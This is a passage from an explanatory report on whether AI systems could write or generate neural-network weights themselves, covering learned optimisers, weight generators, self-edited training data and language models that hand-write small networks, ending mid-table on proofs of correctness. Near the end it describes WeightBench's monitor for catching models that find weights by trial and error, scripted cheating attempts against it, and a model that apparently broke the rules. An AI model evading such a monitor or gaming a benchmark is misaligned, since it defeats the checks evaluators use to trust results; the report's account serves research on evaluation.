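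Naam uses the same model as Cunningham and colleagues, who found a much smaller gap. They estimate that productivity rises 9 percent per index point and that the threshold is 15 percent, so the feedback would have to be about 1.7 times stronger. With their other inputs unchanged, Naam's figure corresponds to a gain of 1.5 to 3 percent per point. Over 16 points, that would make Anthropic's staff about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, while the staff themselves reported a fourfold gain. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Naam's estimate is therefore near the bottom of the reported range, but it may be right, because people often overestimate how much a tool helps them.

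Naam wrote in September 2026, before METR found that AI is roughly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. That finding makes it harder to argue that AI has had little effect on the pace, but it doesn't show that the feedback can sustain itself, because Anthropic's staff and stock of chips are growing too. Naam says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His estimate also describes the feedback from today's methods. A reliable way to write weights could strengthen that feedback, so his estimate is better evidence about the next few models than about a change of method.

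### Improvement by people and AI together

If some parts of research will need people for years, it may be a mistake to aim for AI that works without them. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), both at Meta, propose building AI specifically to do research with people, which they call co-improvement. They argue that this would lead to superintelligence faster and more safely than autonomous self-improvement would.

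Weston and Foerster argue that people and AI working together should find the next breakthrough sooner than either would alone, because they are currently good at different things. Earlier breakthroughs in AI often combined new data with a new method, and people found these combinations only after many dead ends. The image collection ImageNet, for example, made possible the success of AlexNet, the network that drew researchers to deep learning in 2012. Weston and Foerster want developers to measure and train the skills this research takes, from choosing a problem to working out why an experiment failed, as developers already do for coding.

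Weston and Foerster present no measurements, but other work supports their claim for the near future. Forethought expects that when a company's AI systems could match its human researchers, the two together might contribute ten times as much as the researchers alone. This advantage may not last, because once AI can do nearly every task, a team that waits for human decisions will be slower than one that doesn't, just as researchers wait for chips when σ is low. Companies would then have to decide whether keeping people involved was worth the delay.

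The argument for safety does not depend on speed. People who take part in each step can notice when the research is heading somewhere harmful and change the goal. Written weights could make this easier if the AI explained what each part of a new network was for, since gradient descent provides no such explanation. But people would need a way to check the explanation, and if an AI wrote a new network every day, they would have only a day to check each one.

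## Whether networks can learn to update or generate weights better than gradient descent does

Defenders of AI-designed successors need a way to find good weights much faster than gradient descent does. Researchers have been developing two candidates for about ten years. Learned optimisers still use gradients to update weights step by step, while weight generators output finished weights at once. Both now work well enough for researchers to compare them with ordinary training on the same tasks.

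### Training an optimiser

Ordinary gradient descent multiplies each slope by a fixed learning rate. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced this formula with a small network, *g*:

new weights = old weights + *g*(slopes, φ)

Here φ (phi) stands for the small network's own weights. To find a good φ, researchers let *g* train another network for a number of steps, add up the losses along the way, and adjust φ to make the total smaller. Repeating this many times is called meta-training.

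A learned optimiser can work perfectly on its training task and fail badly on a very similar one. The simplest learned optimiser has a single number for φ and changes each weight by −φ times its slope. On the tripling network, with its one example of 2 in and 6 out, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 8φ. Meta-training would settle on φ = 0.125, which removes the whole error in one step. If the example is instead 4 in and 12 out, the right weight is still 3, but the slope is four times as steep, so each step multiplies the error by 1 − 32φ, or −3. The weight jumps from 1 to 9, then to −15, and keeps moving further from 3.

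Andrychowicz and colleagues ran into the same problem. Their optimiser kept a memory of earlier slopes. It handled each weight separately, so it could train networks of any size. On small networks that recognise handwritten digits, it beat Adam (the forerunner of AdamW) and three other standard methods, all with tuned learning rates. It still beat them when the researchers doubled the number of neurons or added a layer, but it stopped working when they changed the rule for how strongly each neuron responds to its input.

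Adam had done the meta-training in those experiments. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) replaced Adam with ten learned optimisers that started from random weights and trained one another. About every three hours, an automatic contest compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one. At first they learned slowly or not at all. After some days they matched Adam with one learning rate for every task, and this improvement sped up their own training. They eventually beat Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task. The experiment ran for ten days on 500,000 processor cores, or nearly 14,000 core-years.

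Each gain sped up the next, so this is a real but narrow case of recursive self-improvement. The optimisers showed their advantage on tasks like those they had trained on, and the loop could improve only the update rule.

Also in 2021, Louis Kirsch and Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to build networks that learn without backpropagation. They replaced each weight with a tiny network and let these networks develop their own learning rules, according to KAUST, the Saudi university where Schmidhuber directs AI research. The resulting rules worked on kinds of problems outside their training. Schmidhuber said they "start to rival" backpropagation, but the work was only a proof of concept.

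### VeLO and its successors

The largest attempt so far is *VeLO*, by Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google (2022). It used about as much computation as 4,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips) running for a month, roughly ten times what it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Backpropagating through thousands of training steps is unstable, so the team changed φ at random and tracked which changes led to better-trained networks.

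VeLO needs no tuning, yet it trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small tasks tested. It was more than four times as fast on about half of them and more than 16 times as fast on 14 percent. However, a single chip could finish each task in under an hour, and many resembled the tasks VeLO had trained on.

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tested VeLO on four larger tasks from an industry benchmark. VeLO needs the number of training steps in advance, and its results depended heavily on that number. Given the full number of steps, it reached the target training loss in time on only one task, but given three-quarters of that number, it reached the target only on a different task. After a fixed number of steps, VeLO had the lowest training loss on one of the four tasks, although the team had not tuned any of the five hand-designed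 optimizers they compared it with. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, report that VeLO did not work on models with more than about 600 million weights.

Thanks to better design, meta-training now takes little compute. *Celo* (2025) retrained VeLO's architecture with a small amount of compute, and a simpler design given the same amount beat it across 17 tasks. Celo2 needed only 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training, on four sets of tiny images. It learns which way to move the weights, rescales every change to a standard size, and lets the user set the step size. In the tripling network, rescaling would have stopped the weight from jumping to 9. Celo2 then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times as many as the networks used in its meta-training, and reached a lower loss than AdamW.

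Celo2 borrows part of its method from the hand-designed rule Muon. The two nearly tied on a smaller language model, where the better version of Celo2 finished with a loss of 3.3559 and Muon with 3.3564.

Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, trained the same kind of optimiser differently. Meta-training normally starts each run from random weights, so the optimiser is trained far more on the beginning of a run than on the end. Huang and colleagues saved networks partway through training and started most runs from those. They also trained the optimiser to imitate Muon at first, then gradually let it depart from Muon wherever that lowered the loss. It outperformed Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion.

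Another recent design has about 37,000 weights of its own and took 0.87 GPU-hours to train. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, store averages of recent and older slopes, and have a network decide how much of each to use. Against carefully tuned standard optimisers, the results are mixed:

| Learned optimiser | Network it trained | Its result | Best standard result |
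|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Image recogniser (ResNet-50) | 76.1% correct | 75.8% (AdamW) |
| Huang and colleagues | Image recogniser (vision transformer) | 76.4% correct | 74.0% (AdamW) |
| Choi and colleagues | Language model, 4.4 million weights | Loss of 3.46 | 3.64 (Adam) |
| Choi and colleagues | Language model, 6.9 million weights | Loss of 4.28 | 4.25 (a refinement of Adam) |
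| Choi and colleagues | Image recogniser, 4.8 million weights | 31.2% correct | 33.5% (AdamW) |

On a language model with 110 million weights, the optimiser from Choi and colleagues and untuned Adam reached the same loss to three decimal places. In their tests, Celo2 did 6 percent worse than untuned Adam on average. The rankings therefore depend heavily on who chooses the tasks and settings. The learned optimiser's clearest saving is in tuning. Searching for good AdamW settings on the image recogniser took 7.5 GPU-hours, more than eight times as long as training the learned optimiser, which then worked on every task without further tuning. However, AdamW with the settings from that search produced a better recogniser than the learned optimiser did.

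Meanwhile, people have designed better optimisers for learned ones to beat. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that Muon needs about half as much computation as AdamW on models with billions of weights. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the 28 highest-scoring language models in one ranking, and all those whose optimisers had been disclosed used a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon.

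Meta-training now takes little compute. The remaining obstacle is that each training example is itself a whole training run, so an optimiser has to learn on small networks and short runs. Celo2 was meta-trained on runs of at most 2,000 steps. The largest K2-Horizon model took 450,000 steps to pre-train, 225 times as many. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisers carry over to larger models less well than the best hand-designed ones, but they think larger-scale meta-training would help.

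A successful learned optimiser would save a useful but limited amount of training time. Each step with Celo2 takes about 1.3 times as long as with Adam. If an optimiser with that overhead needed half as many steps as AdamW, it would cut a three-month run to about two months. Muon may already provide a saving of that size.

### How a weight generator learns

The formula for a weight generator, *H*, is:

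weights = *H*(description)

The description can be a sentence, a set of examples, or a code for the task and the architecture. To train *H*, researchers have it generate a network, run that network on a task, and calculate the loss. Backpropagation then carries the error through the generated network to its weights and from there into *H*, and only the weights of *H* change.

A generator for the tripling network could have one weight, *h*, and take as input the number in the request, *d*, which is 3 for "triple". It outputs *w* = *h* × *d*. If *h* starts at 0.5, *w* is 1.5 and the generated network turns 2 into 3 instead of 6. The slope of the loss for *w* is 2 × 2 × −3, or −12. Since *w* changes by 3 when *h* changes by 1, the slope for *h* is three times as large, −36. With a learning rate of 0.01, *h* rises to 0.86, and the next generated network has a weight of 2.58.

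After enough steps on "double" and "triple", *h* reaches 1. The generator then outputs 7 for "multiply by seven" immediately, without using an example or computing a slope. It was trained only on whether the networks it produced worked, without a list of correct weights. It succeeds on a new request because every request follows the same simple pattern. Researchers do not know how far the abilities of a large model follow such a pattern.

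### Adapters from a description

Most recent weight generators for language models produce adapters instead of whole models. An adapter adds the product of two thin tables of numbers, *B* and *A*, to a large table of weights, *W*, which stays fixed:

adapted weights = *W* + *B* × *A*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If *A* and *B* have a rank of 8, which is a common size, they contain only 65,536 weights in total.

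*Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) describes an early system of this kind. Text-to-LoRA, which Charakorn and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the same for a modern language model. According to *PRISP* (2026), Text-to-LoRA's generator takes a plain-language description of a task and returns matrices *A* and *B* for each layer it adapts, with no fine-tuning on the new task.

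Abdalla, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *Zhyper*, reproduced Text-to-LoRA and compared it with a smaller generator of their own. Both learned from 479 tasks, with 128 descriptions of each, and produced adapters for Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. The tests covered science questions, common sense, mathematics and programming. Averaged over the nine tests for which there is a score from ordinary fine-tuning, the results were:

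| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B with no adapter | 57.8 |
| One ordinary adapter, fine-tuned on many tasks at once | 68.5 |
| Zhyper, a generated adapter for each description | 68.8 |
| Text-to-LoRA, a generated adapter for each description | 69.1 |
| Hyperdecoders, a generated adapter for each question | 70.2 |
| A separate adapter, fine-tuned on each test's own task | 73.0 |

Text-to-LoRA closes about three-quarters of the gap between the plain model and ordinary fine-tuning on each task, but a single adapter that ignores the task description closes 70 percent. Abdalla and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between that adapter and either of the two generators that use descriptions. Most of the gain seems to come from training on many tasks, not from tailoring the weights to the request. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible end to a story,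 Text-to-LoRA scored 65 percent and task-specific fine-tuning scored 88 percent.

Later systems give the generator more to work with than a short task description. The system in *MoEGen* (2026) selects compact codes from a pool for each input and turns them into an adapter, so the language model can change from one question to the next. The one in *Parametric Skills* (2026) converts a written skill into an adapter in one pass. In the first stage of training, the language model must reconstruct the skill's text from the adapter, which checks that the information has reached the weights. Doc-to-LoRA (2026) similarly converts a document into an adapter, so the model could use what it had read without keeping it in the prompt.

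All of these systems change a tiny part of a model that gradient descent has already trained. The rank-8 adapters in Abdalla and colleagues' tests have about 3.4 million weights, or one for every 2,000 in Mistral-7B. Generators can also be much larger than what they produce. Text-to-LoRA needs about 55 million weights to generate those 3.4 million. At the same ratio, generating the largest K2-Horizon model would require training a generator with about 6 trillion weights.

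### Generating whole networks

A generator doesn't have to grow with its target network if it produces one weight at a time. *Universal Hypernetworks for Arbitrary Models* (Zhou, 2026) presents the Universal Hypernetwork, which takes a weight's position in the new network, along with codes for the architecture and the task, and outputs that weight's value. It repeats this for every weight, so the same design can produce networks of different sizes and kinds.

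It had 612,117 weights and generated image recognisers with up to 850,986. The largest of these was right 90.7 percent of the time, against 90.4 percent for the same network trained directly, a difference within the noise. The generated networks did worse on some other tasks. In judging whether film reviews were positive, the generated network scored 86.4 percent and the directly trained one 88.5 percent. On one of the three sets of scientific papers that Zhou used, the scores were 65.3 percent for the generated network and 70.0 percent for the trained one.

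Zhou also trained the generator on many architectures at once and tested it on new ones. When the new networks differed from the training networks in width, it scored 91.5 percent on both. When they differed in depth, its average fell from 88.4 percent on the training networks to 84.3 percent on the new ones, largely because it failed on one network that was deeper than any it was trained on. An AI developer would want a generator that works on new designs, and a deeper network is a mild test of that.

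The experiment closest to recursive self-improvement used a generator to produce a second generator, which produced a third, and so on. The last generator in the chain produced a network that recognises handwritten digits:

| Generated generators in the chain | Accuracy of the final network |
|---|---|
| None | 98.4% |
| One | 98.3% |
| Two | 98.0% |
| Three | 97.4% |

Zhou tested whether such a chain would be stable, and it was. But with three generated generators, the final network made about 60 percent more errors than with none. The chain also still depended on gradient descent, because training passed the error from the final network back through every generator to the first. Recursive self-improvement would require each generator to be better than the one that made it, but here each extra generator made the result slightly worse.

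The facts in a generated network have to come from somewhere, as they do when an AI writes the weights. At about 2 bits per weight, Zhou's generator could hold roughly 150 kilobytes of memorised information, while the largest K2-Horizon model could hold about 95 gigabytes.

The description would have to supply the missing information, so it would need to include an enormous amount of data. Mittal and colleagues identify this as a general weakness, since a generator can take in only so much data at once. They propose feeding it small batches and having it refine its answer after each one. That may well take fewer steps than gradient descent, but it brings back the long sequence of updates that a weight generator was supposed to remove.

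### Copying the training examples

Developers can also train a generator on networks that other people have already trained, much as they train image generators on pictures. This avoids running each generated network on a task. Han and colleagues point out that public collections now contain more trained networks than ever before.

In *Generative Modeling of Weights*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that four well-known generators of this kind mostly produced copies of networks from the training set or simple blends of them, though they had seemed to produce new networks that worked well. Adding random noise to an existing network, or averaging several, was at least as good at producing networks that were both different and accurate. Zeng and colleagues suggested that the generators had too few examples for their size and made too little use of the special structure of weights.

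Part of that structure is that the order of a network's neurons doesn't matter. If two neurons in the same layer swap places, along with their connections, the weights look different but the network behaves the same. A layer of only 20 neurons has about 2.4 billion billion possible orderings. A generator that treats weights as a plain list of numbers treats equivalent networks as unrelated, so it has trouble learning what good networks have in common. Han and colleagues describe methods that put the neurons of separately trained networks into matching order, which often lets researchers merge the networks. These methods might help a generator learn a general pattern, but they can't make up for a shortage of examples.

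The finding applies less directly to Text-to-LoRA and the Universal Hypernetwork. Developers can train both on task results, without finished weights to copy, and both produce usable weights for descriptions that were not in their training data. The finding does weaken the broader idea that a generator could learn from existing trained networks to produce a better one, because none of the four generators did more than recombine what gradient descent had already found.

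### When a generator pays for itself

Researchers justify the computation used to train a generator by spreading it over many uses, which they call amortisation. Suppose that a generator takes 10,000 GPU-hours to train and replaces fine-tuning runs of 10 GPU-hours each. Producing an adapter takes almost no computation, so the generator saves as much as its training used after about 1,000 uses. If each adapter needs another 2 GPU-hours of fine-tuning to be good enough, each use saves only 8 GPU-hours and breaking even takes 1,250 uses. If the generator works for only one request in four, breaking even takes 4,000 requests, even without the extra fine-tuning.

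The same calculation applies to learned optimisers. If VeLO had halved the compute needed for training in general, it would have saved as much compute as its meta-training used once people had applied it to work that would otherwise have taken 8,000 TPU-months. Rezk and colleagues point out that only new tasks count, because meta-training has already found good solutions to the old ones. A generator that works only on tasks close to its training set may never save as much compute as its own training used.

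Amortisation suits a company that sells thousands of customised versions of one model, but not a developer making successors to a leading model, who trains only a few and wants each to be better than the last. If training the generator took as much computation as 100 full-size training runs, it would have to replace more than 100 runs to save any computation. By then, developers would probably have moved on to designs that the generator was not trained on. The calculation would change if a generator trained with little computation on small networks also worked on far larger ones, but nobody has shown that for whole models.

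### Models that write their own training data

A language model can also influence its own weights by writing its own training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced a system called SEAL that does this. Given a passage, the model writes notes on it, such as a list of its implications. Gradient descent fine-tunes the model on these notes, and as a test, the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards notes that lead to better answers, so the model learns to write more useful ones.

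A model of 7 billion weights answered 33.5 percent of the questions correctly after fine-tuning on the passages alone. After reinforcement learning, it answered 47.0 percent with its own notes, compared with 46.3 percent with notes from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. The small model had learned what kind of notes worked best for its own training, information that GPT-4.1 could not have had.

SEAL improves the training recipe, so it belongs at level 1 even though the model is changing itself. It also relies heavily on gradient descent, because testing a set of notes requires a short fine-tuning run. When the team had the model learn one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. The model could choose what to study, but it had no control over which weights changed or what else those weights were used for.

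## Whether language models can write working networks from a description

In SEAL, the model selected what it was trained on, but gradient descent still determined which weights changed. At level 4, the language model sets the weights itself. In November 2026, several teams had language models do this for small networks, without gradient steps and mostly without data. Many of the networks worked, and some are provably correct on every input they were designed for. The best of them are ordinary programs written as weights, so they give only limited support to the idea that an AI could write its own successor.

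### Setting weights by hand

Researchers set weights from rules long before language models could. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Towell and Shavlik, who in 1994 turned rules into a network's starting weights and then trained it. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues introduced Tracr, which automated turning rules into weights for transformers. A person writes a short program in RASP, a language for describing what transformers compute, and Tracr translates it into weights by fixed rules. Lindner and colleagues wanted these compiled weights as test cases for interpretability research, because everyone would already know how the networks worked. A year later, TracrBench used a language model to write the RASP programs, but Tracr still produced the weights.

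Column addition shows how someone can set weights by reasoning. In each column, a person adds two digits, *a* and *b*, and any carry, *c*, from the column to the right. The person writes down the last digit of the total and carries 1 if the total is 10 or more. A network for this job takes *a*, *b* and *c* as inputs and outputs the digit and the new carry.

Weights of 1 are enough to add up the inputs. The carry is harder, because it must jump from 0 to 1 between totals of 9 and 10 and then stay at 1 up to the largest possible total, 19. No weighted sum of the inputs does that. Networks get round the problem with hidden units, which calculate intermediate results. A common type, called a ReLU, outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Each unit can also add a fixed number, its bias, which counts as one of the network's weights. Three hidden units are enough here:

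*h*₁ = ReLU(*a* + *b* + *c*)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*a* + *b* + *c* − 9)

*h*₃ = ReLU(*a* + *b* + *c* − 10)

As the total rises past 9, *h*₂ starts to increase. Past 10, *h*₃ increases at the same rate, so the difference between them stays at 1. That difference is the new carry, and subtracting ten times the carry from the total leaves the digit:

new carry = *h*₂ − *h*₃

digit = *h*₁ − 10*h*₂ + 10*h*₃

| Column | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Digit | New carry |
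|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 5, no carry | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 + 5, carry 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 + 5, carry 1 | 13 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 + 9, carry 1 | 19 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

The network has 20 weights, counting the biases and the zeros, and its designer needed no examples of addition. It has only 200 possible inputs, so anyone can check them all. It can add two ten-digit numbers if it is run ten times, once per column from right to left, with each carry used as an input to the next column.

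### The smallest transformer that can add

The researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a contest to build the smallest transformer that can do such sums. To qualify, a transformer must get at least 99 percent of 10,000 random sums right. The task is harder for a transformer than for the column network, because a transformer reads the problem as a string of tokens and produces the answer one token at a time. It has to match up the right digits and compute the carries itself, since the rules forbid surrounding code specific to addition.

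The contest grew out of a test of two AI coding tools. Papailiopoulos asked each to train the smallest transformer it could for ten-digit addition. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 weights, and Codex produced one with 1,644. By April 2026, other people had reduced the record to 62 weights for trained networks, and the record for hand-coded networks was 10. Both of those networks scored 100 percent. Seven of the 21 hand-coded entries listed AI tools such as Codex, Claude Code or GPT-5.2 Pro. The smallest of those seven had 33 weights, and the six smaller hand-coded entries listed no AI help.

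Gradient descent can therefore miss solutions that exist, because it can only find weights that training can reach from a random start. Hand-coded weights don't have this limit. In the column network, for example, the random starting weights of *h*₂ might make its sum negative for every training example. Its output would then always be 0, even after a tiny change to its weights, so all its slopes would be 0 and gradient descent would never change it. The network needs all three hidden units, so it couldn't learn to add. A network with 300 hidden units could lose many and still learn.

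*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) cites a similar result for the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. A minimal network can run it exactly, but networks of that size rarely learn to. Developers usually give a network many more weights than a task needs, partly because this makes training easier, but entrants in a contest for the smallest network lose that advantage.

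AdderBoard favours hand-coding in other ways too. People have known an exact method for addition for centuries, and it takes a few lines to state. The contest also counts repeated weights only once and ignores fixed codes for the positions of tokens. The record entry has such a code, which repeats every 19 positions and helps bring matching digits together. Part of the solution is therefore in the architecture and doesn't count towards the ten weights. The gap between 10 and 62 is also not a permanent limit of gradient descent, because better training recipes had already made the trained record about 100 times smaller than Claude Code's first attempt.

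### Writing networks that play games

Takehi and colleagues moved from arithmetic to games. They gave GPT-6 Astra the description and source code of three games from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, and asked it to write networks that could play them. The board is a 10-by-10 grid with six kinds of object, so each network has 600 inputs. With two hidden layers of 32 units and six possible moves, each network has 20,486 weights. GPT-6 Astra had to write all of them in one reply, without running any code or testing the network.

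The team compared the results with networks trained by PPO (Proximal Policy Optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning method that uses gradient descent. They also tested whether GPT-6 Astra could read and repair small trained networks. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) sorts the experiments by strength of evidence, and *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (Honnibal, 2026) lists the tools that GPT-6 Astra had in each.

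| Task for GPT-6 Astra | Weights | Tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a trained network plays | 17,253 | None | 4 of 4 correct |
| Name the shape a trained network draws | About 24,000 | None | 3 of 3 correct |
| Name the training language of a small text model | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 correct |
| Repair a controller that never got a car over a ramp | About 172,000 | None | Success rose from 0 to 100% |
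| Write a Breakout player | 20,486 | None | 517 points (PPO: 25) |
| Write an Asterix player | 20,486 | None | 53 points (PPO: 55) |
| Write a Seaquest player | 20,486 | None | 53 points (PPO: 89) |
| Write a player for Go on a 9-by-9 board | 1.5 million | Python and up to 50 test runs | Won 70–79% of games against a PPO network of the same size |

The PPO scores for MinAtar come from networks trained for 500 million steps. The team probably trained PPO poorly, which would make the Breakout result less impressive than it looks. Another study reports 679 points with carefully tuned PPO, although it may have counted points differently.

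In Go, GPT-6 Astra's network did much worse without test runs, winning only 26 to 43 percent of its games against the same opponent. Fifty runs are far too few for a blind search through 1.5 million weights, so GPT-6 Astra probably used them to find mistakes in its design, as a programmer uses tests. Takehi and colleagues had it write only one network for each combination of game and test-run allowance, so the scores are weak evidence of how reliably it can write working networks.

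### Programs in the form of weights

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) repeated the experiments over three days at the Alan Turing Institute. GPT-6 Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307 on Breakout. They averaged 66 on Asterix, slightly above the original score, but 26 on Seaquest, about half the original.

The team also tested whether GPT-6 Astra was reproducing a network from its training data by inventing two versions of Breakout, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. The networks it wrote for these versions averaged 515 on both, while the network for ordinary Breakout scored almost nothing on either. GPT-6 Astra must therefore have been working from each game's code.

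In the original Breakout network, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, and only 6 of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. Two detect which way the ball is moving, and four compute the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The bricks have no effect on how the paddle moves. Many of the weights are in the hundreds, so the units behave like on-off switches. A PPO-trained network uses nearly all of its weights, and half of them are smaller than 0.08.

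Because the network follows a plan, a reader can recover the plan. Goworek and colleagues gave the network to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in separate sessions and asked each for equivalent Python code, without letting them run the network. Both models finished within about six minutes, and both programs made the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

GPT-6 Astra did much worse at reading networks that gradient descent had trained on new games. In a game of Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes but missed the action that whacks a mole, and thought the player caught moles by stepping on them. The first layer of weights makes it easy to see where objects appear, and a person can also see this in a simple heat map, but the rules of the game are much less obvious. Success at writing networks is therefore weak evidence that a model could figure out how a trained one works.

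Goworek and colleagues also asked each model for a Python program that played the same games, a comparison missing from the original experiments:

| Model | Released | Breakout program | Breakout network | Asterix program | Asterix network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 | 3 | 32 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 580 | 31 | 25 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 79 | 31 | 301 | 15 |
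| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 626 | 112 | 74 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 696 | 457 | 127 | 66 |

Every program outscored the network written by the same model. Models from the two leading companies could write a good strategy as code about one generation before they could express it in weights, so the new ability is translating it into weights. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro could still write a good strategy only as code. Its Breakout programs averaged 439 points and its networks between 19 and 68.

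Developers do not seem to have aimed for this ability. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.2 split text into tokens in exactly the same way, which suggests that OpenAI got the improvement by training an existing base model further. Goworek and colleagues suspect that it came from reinforcement learning on programming tasks, which rewards a model for breaking a long job into parts and putting them together correctly. The ability is still improving. The blogger Lex Toumbourou reports that Claude Fable 5.2 did much better than Opus 5.5 in his tests (cited in Downes, 2026, *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*).

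### Unseen games, and further training

Breakout and Go are famous, so a model could have read good strategies for them. Lehmann tested nine language models on 20 unpublished games. Each game is a series of puzzles on a coloured grid, such as matching colours, planning a route through a maze or clicking at the right moment. The models read the game's source code, but Lehmann kept back about half the levels for the test. The models then wrote either a Python program or the roughly 57,000 weights of a network whose design was fixed, and could revise their work up to three times after seeing how it had failed. In another version of the test, they also designed the network.

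| Player | Share of attempts solved on the hidden levels |
|---|---|
| Python programs by the four strongest models | 97–100% |
| Networks that those models designed and wrote | 68–90% |
| Fixed network, weights written by those models | 33–56% |
| Fixed network, weights learned from the visible levels | At most 11% |

Written weights did much better than learned weights in the same network, but the language models were given the rules, while gradient descent had only 15 to 30 starting positions per game to learn from. When Lehmann trained the fixed network on the hidden levels themselves, it could learn them, so the network was not too small. The result shows that knowing the rules helps more than having a few examples, but not that writing weights is a better way to learn from the same evidence.

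The networks that the models designed were again programs written as weights. Zeros made up 93 percent of the weights, and nine-tenths of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. When Lehmann had the models write Python under the same limits on loops and computation, the programs succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, compared with 79 percent for the networks.

One advantage of a network over a program is that gradient descent can improve it. An AI might write a rough version of its successor and then improve it by training, much as Towell and Shavlik did with their rules. In Lehmann's tests, this failed. The first PPO update removed most of the written network's ability, and so did a random change of the same size. Two of three models could write weights that withstood about 10,000 times as much random noise, but PPO's first update to those networks was also 10 to 100 times larger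 and still removed most of their ability. Training the best model's designs from random weights succeeded in only 1 percent of attempts.

Lehmann tried one training method on games that reward only complete success, so other combinations of written weights and training may work. Kim's language model combines them successfully. Its written tables stay frozen while gradient descent trains a separate network on top of them, so training can't damage the tables. The finished model's perplexity, roughly the number of words it is choosing between at each point, was 46.4, compared with 52.1 for a model without tables but with the same number of trained weights. Making the network 1.5 times larger would have given about the same improvement.

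### Typing weights and writing code that builds them

GPT-6 Astra wrote out every weight of its MinAtar networks in its reply, but for Go it wrote a Python program that filled in the network's 1.5 million weights. Honnibal complains that the summary of the experiments makes these different methods look like one ability.

Typing the weights directly is a more surprising achievement than writing a program to set them, because the model has to keep track of the whole design without calculating anything in code. Typing also requires so much planning that in five of nine runs, Opus 5.5 used its entire output allowance on it and never wrote a weight. A program can set a million weights in one line, so any attempt to write a large network would almost certainly use one.

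In most of the later experiments, language models write such programs, which makes *weight-space programming* close to what Tracr does. But Tracr needs a person to supply a formal program, which it then translates exactly. A language model starts from plain language or a game's code, has to invent the method, and can make mistakes.

A model that can run Python could also find working weights by trial and error, which would not count as level 4. Marasini and colleagues built WeightBench to rule this out. The model works in a sealed environment without the usual software for running networks. A monitor tracks every calculation that involves the weights and looks for the pattern of a running network, in which one layer's output passes through a unit such as a ReLU and into the next layer. If the monitor or a later audit finds forbidden steps, the attempt scores zero until a person reviews it.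 The team tried 29 scripted ways of cheating. The audit caught 28, and the environment blocked the other.

Scores run from 0 to 1. Six of the 42 tasks ask for weights from a blank start, including players for Breakout and Go:

| Model | Score for writing networks |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.57 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.00 |

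The two best models can therefore write working networks without trial and error. This part of the benchmark separated the models more clearly than any other, and the three Claude models' scores rose steadily with size. DeepSeek may have scored zero partly because it broke the rules, since the audit set aside 13 of its 42 attempts across the whole benchmark. The models did far worse at compressing a network without any data, where the best score was 0.24.

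### Proving that a written network is correct

Testing a network on a sample of inputs can miss rare mistakes. Because written networks have simple weights and a known plan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues could often prove that a network was right on every input. They started with 15 networks that a Claude model had made from plain-language specifications by writing Python programs that built the weights. The largest, which checks whether a chess king is under attack, has 194,618 weights.

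Testing a network on every possible input may not prove it correct, because computers round numbers. In the usual 32-bit format, the result of a long sum can depend on the order in which the terms are added, which differs between chips. But the format holds every whole number up to 2^24, or about 16.8 million, exactly. If the terms are whole numbers whose absolute values add up to no more than that, no rounding occurs in any order. In the column-addition network, the largest such total is 19 + 100 + 90 = 209, so checking its 200 inputs once would prove it correct on any chip that follows the standard rules of arithmetic. The same reasoning works for fractions such as a half or a quarter.

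For networks with too many inputs to test, the team used other methods:

| Network | Weights | What the proof covers | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor arithmetic on 8-bit numbers | 8,840 | All 327,680 inputs | Test every input | 4.5 seconds |
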